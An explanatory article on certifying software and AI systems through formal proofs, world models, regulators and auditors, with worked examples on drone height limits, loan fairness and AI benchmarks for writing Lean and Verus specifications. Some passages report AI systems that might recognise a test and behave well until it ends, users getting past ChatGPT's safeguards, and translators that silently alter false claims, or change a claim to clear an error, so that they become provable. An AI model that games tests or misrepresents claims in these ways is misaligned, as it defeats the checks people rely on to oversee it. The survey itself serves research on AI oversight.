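# Certifying software and AI systems against society's rules, and why verifying code at scale is hard

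## The proposal that machines run only certified programs

Several AI safety researchers have proposed that powerful computers should run a program only after checking evidence, supplied with the program, that it obeys publicly agreed rules. Today, a processor executes whatever its owner loads, and courts and regulators deal with any harm afterwards.

Suppose a public rule forbids programs on a data centre's AI chips from sending data to any address outside an approved list. Before running a customer's program, the machine looks for a certificate, which is evidence attached to the program that it meets the rule. The machine runs the program only if it has a certificate that passes the machine's check, whoever the customer is.

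### What such a machine would check

Programmers write source code in languages such as C or Rust, which other people can read. Processors cannot execute source code, so a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that almost nobody can read. Reviewers therefore mostly study the source code while the machine runs the binary, and someone has to establish that the two correspond.

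Cryptography helps tie a certificate to a file. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that in practice changes whenever the file changes, so a certificate that contains a program's hash applies only to that exact program. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows who issued the certificate, but not whether the issuer was right about the program.

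The usual way to test whether a program obeys a rule is to run it on some inputs and watch what it does. Tests find many faults but cover very few of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer trying a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

Formal verification replaces test runs with a mathematical proof that a program, or a model of it, meets its specification for every input covered. The specification states in a formal language what the program must or must not do. In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2026) gives the example of a function from a cryptographic library that does arithmetic on large numbers, each stored in five 64-bit pieces. Its programmers wrote it for speed, so a reader cannot easily see that it is correct.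 The specification requires the output to equal the input modulo a fixed number p, and each of the five pieces to stay below a bound.

A proof checker is a small program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. The checker, the mathematical description of the processor, or the processor itself may contain a mistake. Engineers call these the trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct.

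This proposal is a poor fit for AI systems. A language model consists of a fairly short program and an enormous file of numbers, the neural network weights adjusted during training. The program mostly multiplies and adds. The model's behavior depends on the weights, so a reviewer could read the whole program without learning whether the model will help somebody make a pathogen.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's design

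*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) sets out the most ambitious version of the proposal. Steve Omohundro is a computer scientist who runs the research organisation Beneficial AI Research. The paper is a manifesto about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, and it uses its own terms.

They call a system provably compliant if it provably meets a formal specification, whether it consists of hardware, software, social arrangements or a mixture. Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a formal proof of its compliance, an idea they take from the computer scientist George Necula's work in the 1990s. Their examples of provably compliant hardware are a lock that opens only for the correct key, an aircraft that will not fly into a building, and a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computation)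 that runs only proof-carrying code.

A provable contract applies a rule to a device by having secure hardware check compliance with a formal specification before the device acts. Tegmark and Omohundro present this as a generalisation of blockchain "smart contracts", programs that carry out a payment when set conditions hold. Provable meta-contracts constrain how other contracts are made and changed. A meta-contract might fix the voting procedure for amending a rule, or require every contract to comply with local law. They suggest that a meta-contract at the highest level might encode basic human values.

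In an example of how the proposal's parts would work together, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to synthesise its DNA and send drones to spread it. Provable contracts could stop the plan at every stage. The design software would release no design without a safety proof, the data centre's GPUs would run no uncertified program, the synthesis machine would make no DNA without a proof and the drones would not take off. This requires a mathematical definition of which DNA is dangerous, though a list of permitted sequences would serve as a crude version.

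Their path to such a world has three steps:

1. AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI systems rewrite what they have discovered as proof-carrying code.
3. Industry adopts a global standard for hardware and operating systems that run only code which proves its own compliance, with specifications that grow stricter as the risk grows.

Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move to the GPUs that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. They also mention other controls that become possible once hardware checks programs, such as programs that expire on a set date, chips that work only in permitted places, and chips that stop unless a regulator keeps sending them cryptographic tokens.

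They call one part of the plan controversial: the programs that people finally deploy would mostly not be neural networks, because the insides of language models look too messy to verify. They expect to lose little by this. In their view, a neural network's strength is how it learns. Its output changes smoothly with its weights, so training can improve it in small steps, which nobody can do with ordinary program text. Once training has found a good algorithm, they expect conventional software to run it just as fast. Either a language model would write that software directly, or researchers would extract it from the trained network through mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour.

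In an earlier talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described how he and the physicist Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then turned the learned procedure into Python code, and they proved in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Addition is a very easy case because it has an exact definition and an algorithm that children learn at school. Nobody has a comparable definition of sound medical advice. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that a system may need to reach AGI level before it can turn its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late.

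### Who does what, and who may not

Producing proof-carrying code takes four tasks: finding the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping them notice omissions. AI may do the other three tasks and write any program except the proof checker.

This division works because checking a proof is easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one means searching an enormous space, while a checker only has to read the steps in order. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the formal language Metamath that takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. Omohundro's later essay *Regulating AGI* cites a Metamath checker of 708 lines. A competent programmer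 can read either, so nobody needs to understand the AI, its code or its proof, all of which may be far too long to follow. The check need not slow the machine down much, since an operating system can remember which programs have already passed.

The checker's few hundred lines still run on a Python interpreter, an operating system and a chip, and a fault in any of these could make it accept a bad proof. The design therefore extends proof to the operating system and the hardware, which would otherwise have to be trusted without proof.

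Tegmark and Omohundro think certification can start before anyone formalises "do no harm". A rule that nobody may access a computer without valid credentials is quite easy to write down, and programs that provably obeyed it would already make AI harder to steal or misuse.

The proposal's legal model is drug regulation. Before selling a new drug in the US, a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it meets safety standards. The developer of a potentially harmful AI system would bear the same burden, with standards that society has agreed on. Unlike drug rules, these would be enforced fully automatically. Governments would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that the hardware does not run code without a proof of compliance. The proposal's proponents also expect the requirement to make developers spend heavily on safety research, as drug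 companies do on clinical trials.

The comparison with drug approval supports Tegmark and Omohundro's view of who should bear the burden of proof much better than their view of what evidence should meet it. A clinical trial tests a drug on a sample of patients, and the FDA's experts weigh the statistical results against the drug's benefits. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this sort of evidence inadequate for AGI.

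### The argument that only proof will do

The paper's subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument assumes an adversary more capable than any human, either an AI system or a person using one. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable enough adversary may well find. Weaker evidence is not enough, because the same adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs, but cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement, however intelligent it is.

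On this view, present safety methods are inherently inadequate. Evaluations, the tests that developers run before release, can show that a model has a problem but cannot show that it has none. RESI, a nonprofit institute for research on AI that is safe by design, takes the same position on testing. Training a model on human preferences makes bad behaviour rarer, but Tegmark and Omohundro cite a theoretical result that a process which weakens an unwanted behaviour without removing it leaves the model open to adversarial prompts. Careful laboratories would not be enough either, because people can download powerful models and run them on any hardware they can get. This is why the proposal extends to the chips themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the expense with world output, which was about $105 trillion in 2023, and ask how much of that human survival is worth.

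The argument is a strong criticism of testing, but it has gaps as a case for relying on proof alone. A proof covers only what the specification and the model of the machine cover, so an attacker could bribe the operator, or find a harm that the specification omits, without contradicting any theorem. How hard a violation is to find also matters. Someone with unlimited time could forge any digital signature in practical use by trying every key, and cryptographers rely on that search taking longer than anyone has. Tegmark and Omohundro's own hardware would check such signatures, so their scheme already relies in one place on an attack being impractical rather than impossible. It is hard to see why that standard should be good enough there and nowhere else.

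### Guaranteed safe AI

Eight months later, both men joined fifteen other researchers, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in proposing a broader and more cautious design. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces auditable evidence that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

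The world model is the main addition. Without one, a proof can only relate a program's inputs to its outputs, but a rule against injuring people concerns the effects of those outputs in the world. For a self-driving car, the world model would include the road, the weather, the sensors and the behaviour of other drivers. The specification might be a ranked set of rules about traffic law and physical harm.

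A guarantee in this sense may be a bound on the probability of harm, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro mostly wrote about things a system provably cannot do. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a proof's guarantee. Suppose a correct proof covers n steps of operation and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million.

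They grade each component on a scale, according to how much safety it would give if it worked:

- World models start at level 0, where the assumptions stay implicit in the training data. At level 3 human experts have fully audited a causal model, and at level 4 the model is a provably sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world.
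- Specifications start with none at all. Level 1 is the intuition of human judges, and level 2 is a rule in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets. Level 7, the top, would encode everything humans want in every context.
- Verifiers range from no quantitative guarantee (level 0) to a proof short enough for people to read and check (level 10). Automated attempts to provoke bad behaviour from outside reach level 4. Strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

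Like Tegmark and Omohundro, they think tests alone cannot support high confidence. They observe that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers, for example, may grow more aggressive towards such cars once they are used to them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A sufficiently capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

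Their design leaves more room for neural networks than the 2023 plan does, because the AI may remain uninterpretable as long as the verifier approves its output. During operation, a monitor checks for signs that the world model is inaccurate. If it finds any, a simpler backup system takes over, because simply switching off a controller would be unsafe in, for example, a moving car. Developers can also limit a deployment to a fixed period and verify the system again before renewing it, so that each proof has to cover a shorter period of behaviour.

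Dalrymple and colleagues discuss politics only briefly. They say the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, and that developers should have to demonstrate safety when the risk exceeds some threshold. They add that explicit assumptions give regulators and the public specific claims to dispute. They also list provably compliant hardware as one option for protecting the lowest layer. They acknowledge that a technical solution is not enough unless people implement it globally, but largely leave that problem to others.

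### Regulators and human assessors

A regulator could require evidence of safety before a system is used without requiring proof. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI be required to show a regulator that they are keeping each of several risks below a threshold the regulator has set. Its illustrative thresholds include one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control, one in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens national security or democratic institutions, and one in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

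The evidence could be of several kinds. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs, and cognitive evidence comes from its internals. A developer might have to show, for instance, that its tools can distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one when both give identical answers. Developmental evidence concerns the training process and would include formal proofs, though no one has any. Wasil and colleagues add operational evidence, such as information security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies.

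The proposal's leading precedent is nuclear power. Designers of a US reactor have to show that the expected frequency of core damage is below one in 10,000 years. Engineers can support such a number by combining the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but a language model has no comparable parts. The proposal's example thresholds also don't specify whether a limit such as one in 100,000 applies per year, per model or over the whole future, which would be three very different rules. The proposal establishes who must convince whom, but leaves open how anyone could honestly arrive at the figure.

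The oldest and most familiar form of certification relies on human assessors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* (2024) summarises a report by a working group of experts. The group defines certification as an independent body attesting that an organisation, or its staff, systems or products, meets specified objective standards. It wants governments, rather than the people who set the standards, to decide which social objectives the standards should serve. Governments could create demand for certification by preferring certified systems when they buy, and could make it compulsory for high-risk uses. In January 2026, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of the most advanced models on the principle that AI companies should not assess themselves (Fortune, 2026).

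| Design | Who writes the rule | What counts as evidence | When the check happens | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Society agrees on standards, and people turn them into formal specifications | A formal proof that a small checker accepts | Before a program runs or a device acts | The hardware, under a legal duty on its providers |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | Collective deliberation sets the acceptable risk, and experts formalise it | A proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, relative to a world model | Before deployment and during operation | A verifier that blocks outputs, a backup system, and regulators |
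| Wasil and colleagues | A regulator sets risk categories and thresholds | Tests, study of the model's internals, the training record and company practices | Before development or deployment | Law |
| Schwartz Reisman Institute | Governments set objectives, and standards bodies fill in the detail | An independent body's attestation | At the time of the assessment | Buyers' requirements, and law for high-risk uses |

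The rules further down the table are more complex, and the checks on them are less rigorous. An assessor can judge whether a hiring system is fair, even though no one knows how to state fairness fully in a formal language. A chip cannot repeat that judgement, but it can check the assessor's signature, so a machine could enforce a human certificate as strictly as a mathematical proof. The certificate's reliability then depends on whether the assessor deserves trust and on who chose the assessor.

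### What the authors have done since

Tegmark has turned to making verified software easier to produce. In a second talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) described "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification, an AI writes both the code and the proof, and a small program checks the proof. At the time, language models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use for formal proofs. When a person supplied the code and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

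Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is applying these tools to the messaging app Signal. In April 2026 it planned to verify the abstract protocols and the individual functions first, then connect the two. The foundation also publishes "trust pages" for verified libraries, and its tools list every step that a proof assumes and give a reason for each. The division of labour is almost the same as in 2023. People write the specifications, AI agents write the proofs and Lean checks them, but people now also review the proofs for readability and ease of maintenance.

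Omohundro still proposes provable contracts and contrasts them with liability law. Suing the maker of a harmful system works only if someone can identify the maker, and anybody can now download an open model and alter it anonymously. Omohundro wants "Humans-Define-the-Loop", in which people write contracts that gatekeeper programs enforce, to replace "humans in the loop", who are too slow and too easy to blackmail or deceive. Bodies such as the US standards agency NIST could write the contracts for common security properties. Omohundro accepts that people with untracked computers will run whatever they like, so the proposal puts much of the control at the places where AI acts on the world. For example, a cloud provider could put each model's hash in a signed record for others to check before they run the model.

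The lead author of the 2024 paper, David Dalrymple, took its ideas to ARIA, a British government research agency, as director of a programme that now has £59 million in funding. Under its first thesis, in early 2024, the programme aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through verifiable gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had dropped its plan to train specialised AI because ordinary frontier models were about to acquire the needed skills. Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, writes in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely". The money, including £18 million once meant for machine learning, now goes to verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. Dalrymple remains as technical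 advisor.

ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the agency's reason, which is that fast progress had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might stay out of open circulation. A gate protects little if the same capability is available outside it. Bengio, who has since founded the nonprofit LawZero to work on safer AI designs, told Fortune (2026) that many leaders of the big laboratories share these concerns about risk, yet companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. People in that position are unlikely to volunteer for hardware that blocks their programs. In practice, work on the proposal has gone mainly into producing proofs, and much less into making machines require them.

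### From the rule to the running machine

For the data centre in the opening example to refuse the right programs, and only those, a chain of conditions has to hold:

1. People have agreed on a rule.
2. Someone has turned the rule into a specification, and the formal version still means what the public version meant.
3. A proof, or some weaker certificate, shows that the program meets the specification.
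4. The certificate belongs to the exact binary that the machine is about to load. Ammann lists this among the open problems: an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in question and not some other one.
5. The machine performs the check, and its owner cannot switch the check off.
6. Some authority decides which rules, checkers and signing keys the machine accepts, and who may change them.

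Strength in one part of a certification does not make up for weakness in another. As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The customer's program may be proven to send no network traffic to unlisted addresses and still leak data by varying how much power the chip draws, if the specification does not forbid it.

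## Turning a social rule into a specification

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but not that it is the theorem people wanted. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) lists two questions that a passing proof leaves open: whether the mathematical model matches the real program, and whether the specification matches what people meant. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, someone has to decide whether "correct" means that items leave in the order they arrived, that one stalled part cannot hold up all the others, or only that the program never touches memory it shouldn't. Someone also has to decide whether to assume that the machine can run out of memory.

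A public rule leaves many more such decisions open, and most people who agreed to the rule will never read its formal version.

### A height limit for drones

Even a rule about as precise as public rules get, such as "No drone may fly above 120 metres", can leave open where the height is measured from. Suppose a drone takes off from the top of a vertical cliff 200 metres high, climbs 100 metres and flies 30 metres out past the edge. It is 100 metres above its take-off point, 300 metres above the ground directly below it, and about 104 metres from the nearest point of the cliff. European Union law sets the limit by distance from the nearest point of the earth's surface, so the flight is allowed. A programmer who measured from the ground directly below would forbid it. Measuring from the take-off point gives the right answer here, but the wrong one on a long hillside, where the ground can fall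 away by hundreds of metres under a drone that flies level.

On flat, empty ground the three definitions agree, so take that case. Let h be the drone's true height and m the reading of its altimeter, both in metres. The drone's controller works in short cycles. In each cycle it reads m and sends a command to the motors. The model of the drone has four parts:

- At the start, h = 0.
- In every cycle, the reading is wrong by at most 3 metres: |m − h| ≤ 3.
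- At every moment of a cycle in which the controller commands a climb, h is at most 0.5 metres above its value at the start of the cycle.
- In any other cycle, h does not rise.

A state is one possible combination of true height, reading and controller memory. It is reachable if the drone can get there from the start through steps that the model allows. The specification is then:

∀s (Reachable(s) → h(s) ≤ 120)

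The formula requires the true height to be at most 120 metres in every reachable state. The controller never observes the true height, so a limit on the measured height, m ≤ 120, would be easier to test, but it would allow a drone to fly at 123 metres. The limit must also apply at every moment. If the model limited the height only at the end of each cycle, a drone could climb to 125 metres and drop back between two readings without breaking the rule. To obey the formula, a controller needs a margin for the sensor error and for one cycle's climb. Proving that a particular controller keeps that margin is a separate task.

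The proof assumes that all four parts of the model are physically accurate. The last one fails in an updraft, because rising air can lift a drone whose motors are only holding it level. The sensor assumption can fail when the weather changes, because many small drones estimate their height from air pressure. Near sea level, pressure drops by about one hectopascal for every 8 metres of climb, so if the pressure at ground level rises by one hectopascal during a flight, the altimeter reads about 8 metres too low. The theorem is still true when this happens, but it doesn't apply to the drone because one of its assumptions is false.

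Engineers can weaken an assumption so that the guarantee covers more situations. They might allow for updrafts that lift the drone by up to 0.2 metres per cycle. The controller then needs a larger margin and motors that can bring the drone down faster than the air lifts it. If the assumption allows strong enough updrafts, no controller could satisfy the specification.

The formula is also stricter than the law. EU rules let a drone fly up to 15 metres above an obstacle taller than 105 metres, if it stays within 50 metres of the obstacle and whoever is responsible for it has asked for the flight. US rules have a similar exception for structures, and they let the pilot break the limit as far as an emergency requires. A drone bound by the formula could not inspect the top of a 150-metre chimney or climb above the limit to avoid a helicopter. Adding the chimney exception would require a map of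 obstacles, their heights and a trustworthy record of the request. The emergency exception is harder to add. The law relies on the pilot's judgement at the time and lets officials review it afterwards, so nobody has had to write the definition of "emergency" that a machine would need to enforce the rule in advance.

### When fairness has several definitions

For "do not discriminate", people disagree about the meaning of the main word. Take a program that decides which applicants get a bank loan. Statisticians commonly use three definitions of fairness between two groups of applicants:

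- **Equal approval:** the program approves the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates:** among people who would repay, the program approves the same share of each group, and the same holds among people who would default.
- **Equal reliability:** among the people it approves, the same share of each group repays.

Each is easy to write as a formula. Suppose half the applicants in group A would repay a loan, but only a fifth of those in group B would. In both groups, the program approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would default.

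| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay, and approved | 400 | 160 |
| Would default, and approved | 100 | 160 |
| Share of applicants approved | 50% | 32% |
| Share of approved who repay | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but the approval rates and the reliability are not. A cleverer program would not solve this. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, t the share of those people whom the program approves, and f the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. The program then approves a share of the group equal to

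tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

and the share of approved people who repay is

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

Equal error rates mean that t and f are the same for both groups. If p differs, the approval rates can then be equal only if t = f, meaning the program approves good and bad risks at the same rate. The second expression then reduces to p, so reliability differs between the groups. Therefore, when repayment rates differ, no program that approves anyone can satisfy all three definitions. Even a program that predicted every repayment perfectly would approve more of group A.

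Someone has to choose between the definitions before any proof can begin, and the choice is political. It also affects how long a certificate stays valid. All three definitions depend on who applies as well as on the program. If a recession changes who can repay, a program that had equal approval rates last year may break the rule this year, even though the program itself has not changed. The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot fully measure the error rates.

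A fourth definition avoids these problems by requiring the decision to stay the same when only the applicant's group changes. This depends only on the program, and a verifier could prove it for every input. But a program that meets this definition could still use the applicant's postcode, which may reveal the group almost as well.

### Harm and the model of the world

A specification of "do no harm" needs the kind of world model Dalrymple and colleagues proposed, because the same DNA sequence may be harmless in a sealed laboratory and deadly outside it.

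Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds prefers threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether it would. The talk's main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's idea that DNA synthesis machines should prove that their products are safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and the proof would also need quantum chemistry far beyond what anyone can compute.

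Andrew Dickson published a longer critique in 2024, and Omohundro replied in detail. Dickson's basic objection is that proofs work on systems of symbols with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete rules. Omohundro disputes this for physics, arguing that the known theories of particles and gravity cover everything in ordinary experience. He also argues that people can prove facts about a system without simulating it. For example, a weight on an ideal spring conserves energy, which limits its motion for all time.

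Both replies are reasonable, but neither provides a rule for "safe for humans". Nobody knows of a conserved quantity that separates harmless viruses from dangerous ones, and nobody can calculate the course of an infection from particle physics. Dickson's objection is therefore strong for biology, but much weaker for digital electronics, because engineers design circuits to follow simple rules.

Dickson also points to the amount of computation required. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell containing 2 billion atoms. Predicting what a new virus would do to a person could mean simulating 36 trillion larger cells for years. Omohundro answers that the synthesis machine could require a digital signature from a database of safe sequences or from a committee that reviews new research, so it would not need to judge the biology itself. Secure hardware could guarantee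 that the machine makes nothing unsigned.

This is a good specification, and engineers could plausibly prove that a machine meets it. But this would prove just that the machine makes only signed sequences, and people's safety would depend on the judgement of whoever signs them. Omohundro's answer makes the synthesis machine practical by giving up the proof of safety that was the 2023 paper's goal.

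A good model would also need data about the present state of the world. Dickson cites a project in which Google scientists spent years mapping a fragment of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 billion terabytes. Omohundro argues that the accuracy a model needs depends on how capable the adversary is, and that nobody should expose the public to a system whose safety they cannot bound. This policy would be very strict if applied to "do no harm". Society accepts many medicines on trial evidence, although no one can derive their effects from a model of the body.

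Even a successful guarantee covers only what its model includes. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their result covered errors in the code, but the landing also depended on the parachute, the radar and the Martian weather. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X is closer to the drone example, and guarantees about it are limited in the same way. In 2015 researchers published proofs about part of its behaviour, which assume that aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical faults. The researchers used simulation to study many of the problems they uncovered.

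Omohundro replies that engineers already follow precise rules to build bridges that stand for centuries, and that a formal proof would let anyone check that a design follows those rules without having to trust the designer. Another participant in the exchange objects that these rules work because bridge designers want their bridges to stay up. Someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. This is a serious problem for Tegmark and Omohundro, because they demand proof mainly to guard against a very capable adversary.

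Omohundro accepts that current engineering practice would not withstand such an adversary, and wants to extend formal models to deeper layers of each system. The example is Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips in which a program repeatedly accesses the same cells until bits in nearby cells flip. The digital model of the chip omits this effect, so Omohundro proposes adding a formal model of the chip's electrical behaviour. That could well stop Rowhammer. But engineers know to model this effect because someone has already found the attack, and a proof does not reveal the next effect that the model leaves out.

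Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications, where major help might come only with superintelligence. Omohundro expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. Proofs have since become much easier to produce, as Omohundro predicted. AI systems now also write useful models of software, though nothing similar exists for the human body.

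In the exchange, Omohundro mainly wants to protect software, cryptography and hardware from attack, and to make devices obey explicit rules such as a signature requirement. These aims are narrower than the 2023 paper's. Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's objections do little to weaken the case for these aims, because engineers can state many of the rules involved exactly. The objections still hold against a machine-checked rule that forbids harm in general.

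### How well AI writes specifications

People are unlikely to write every specification by hand, so several research groups have measured how often AI systems translate ordinary language into formal statements correctly. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how small a mistake can be, using the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a maximum somewhere on the set. One Lean version is right. A second omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes the statement false. A third swaps two phrases, so it means only that for every point y there is some point x where the function is at least as large as it is at y. That is trivially true, since x can be y. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements, and an AI could then prove the trivial one.

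Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how common such mistakes are. They had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from four university mathematics textbooks into Lean. A translation passed if it compiled, meaning it was well-formed Lean, and if two language models each scored it at least 9 out of 10 for meaning. The best system was an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read its error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2 per cent of the statements but passed the whole test for only 57.7 per cent. Human reviewers checked the 67 translations that compiled but failed on meaning, and found 54 wrong and 13 right. Counting those 13 as correct would raise the agent's score to about 63 per cent.

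Most of the agent's advantage in compiling came from Lean's error messages. Nearly half of the extra statements that compiled thanks to this feedback had the wrong meaning, because an agent can get rid of an error by changing the claim.

Newer models are much better. One of the two judges accepted 21 per cent of the translations that GPT-5.2 wrote in a single attempt, and 83 per cent of those by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5. A closer review found real errors in only 4 of the two newer models' 54 rejected translations, although Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the reviewers. In November 2026, experts judged 473 of 494 items (95.7 per cent) faithful in the output of *Paper2Lean* (2026), a system that formalises whole research papers. Everything had compiled, including the 21 items that misstated their source. At that error rate, a translated rulebook of fifty clauses would have about a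 90 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake, if the errors were independent.

Translators do worse when the original statement is false. This matters for certification, because an applicant's safety argument may contain false claims. Experts found that *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs one step at a time, had mistranslated about 2 per cent of the correct steps but nearly a fifth of the incorrect ones. A common cause was a student's mistake that made a formula ill-formed, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the formula, and the translator kept revising it until the mistake was gone.

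In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect, which they call silent correction. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical arguments that human experts had found free of errors, and had a language model alter each step slightly to make it false. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automated prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover could prove the translation of a false step, the translator had almost certainly changed the step's meaning.

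In one case, the altered step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. A translator called Kimina wrote the false claim in Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. When Kimina translated the correct version, it properly declared x to be a real number.

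All four specialised translators often corrected errors silently, and those best at translating true statements did it most. This is probably because their developers trained them to produce statements that Lean can prove. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less. The test can miss other failures. For example, a translator that turned every true statement into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

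Contradictory assumptions would be just as harmful in the drone specification. If the model required the altimeter to be both exact and wrong by a metre, for example, there would be no reachable states, and every controller would provably obey the height limit. One simple safeguard is to require an example flight that satisfies all the assumptions.

### Checking a specification against something else

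Programming problems are closer to certification than textbook theorems are. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, took 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and asked AI agents to write specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies programs in the language Rust. Their simplest illustration is a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number is absent. They show four ways to get this wrong:

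- requiring every number to be larger than the one before, which rejects valid lists with repeated numbers
- forgetting to require that the list be sorted
- leaving out the answer −1
- accepting any position where the number occurs, instead of only the first

The last mistake would let a faulty program earn a valid proof. Leaving out −1 would prevent a correct program from getting one.

Agarwal and colleagues made the specifications executable so that they could test them on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong answers. Contestants had designed some of these tests to break their rivals' programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8 per cent of the problems. Other leading models managed between 51.1 and 57.8 per cent, and open-source models at most 25.5 per cent. The models often failed on problems for which they could write correct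 code. A language model acting as judge missed 26 per cent of the failures that the tests caught, so asking another AI whether a specification looks right is a weak check.

For large systems, researchers can compare a formal model with the behaviour of the running code. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI systems can model eleven pieces of real software in TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. It checks whether each TLA+ model is grammatical, runs, conforms to recorded behaviour of the real software, and satisfies properties such as "two threads never hold the same lock". Leading language models in May 2026 scored close to 100 per cent on grammar but averaged about 46 per cent on conformance and 41 per cent on the required properties, according to the benchmark developers' SIGOPS article, *Can LLMs model real world systems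 in TLA+*.

The models often described a textbook system rather than the actual one. When the developers asked Claude to model the database Etcd, the result closely resembled the appendix of a well-known paper on Raft, the method Etcd uses to keep copies of its data consistent. Another model described how servers running the coordination software ZooKeeper elect a leader. In the real code, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but the AI's version kept both, as is standard in textbooks. It therefore allowed vote counts that could never occur in ZooKeeper.

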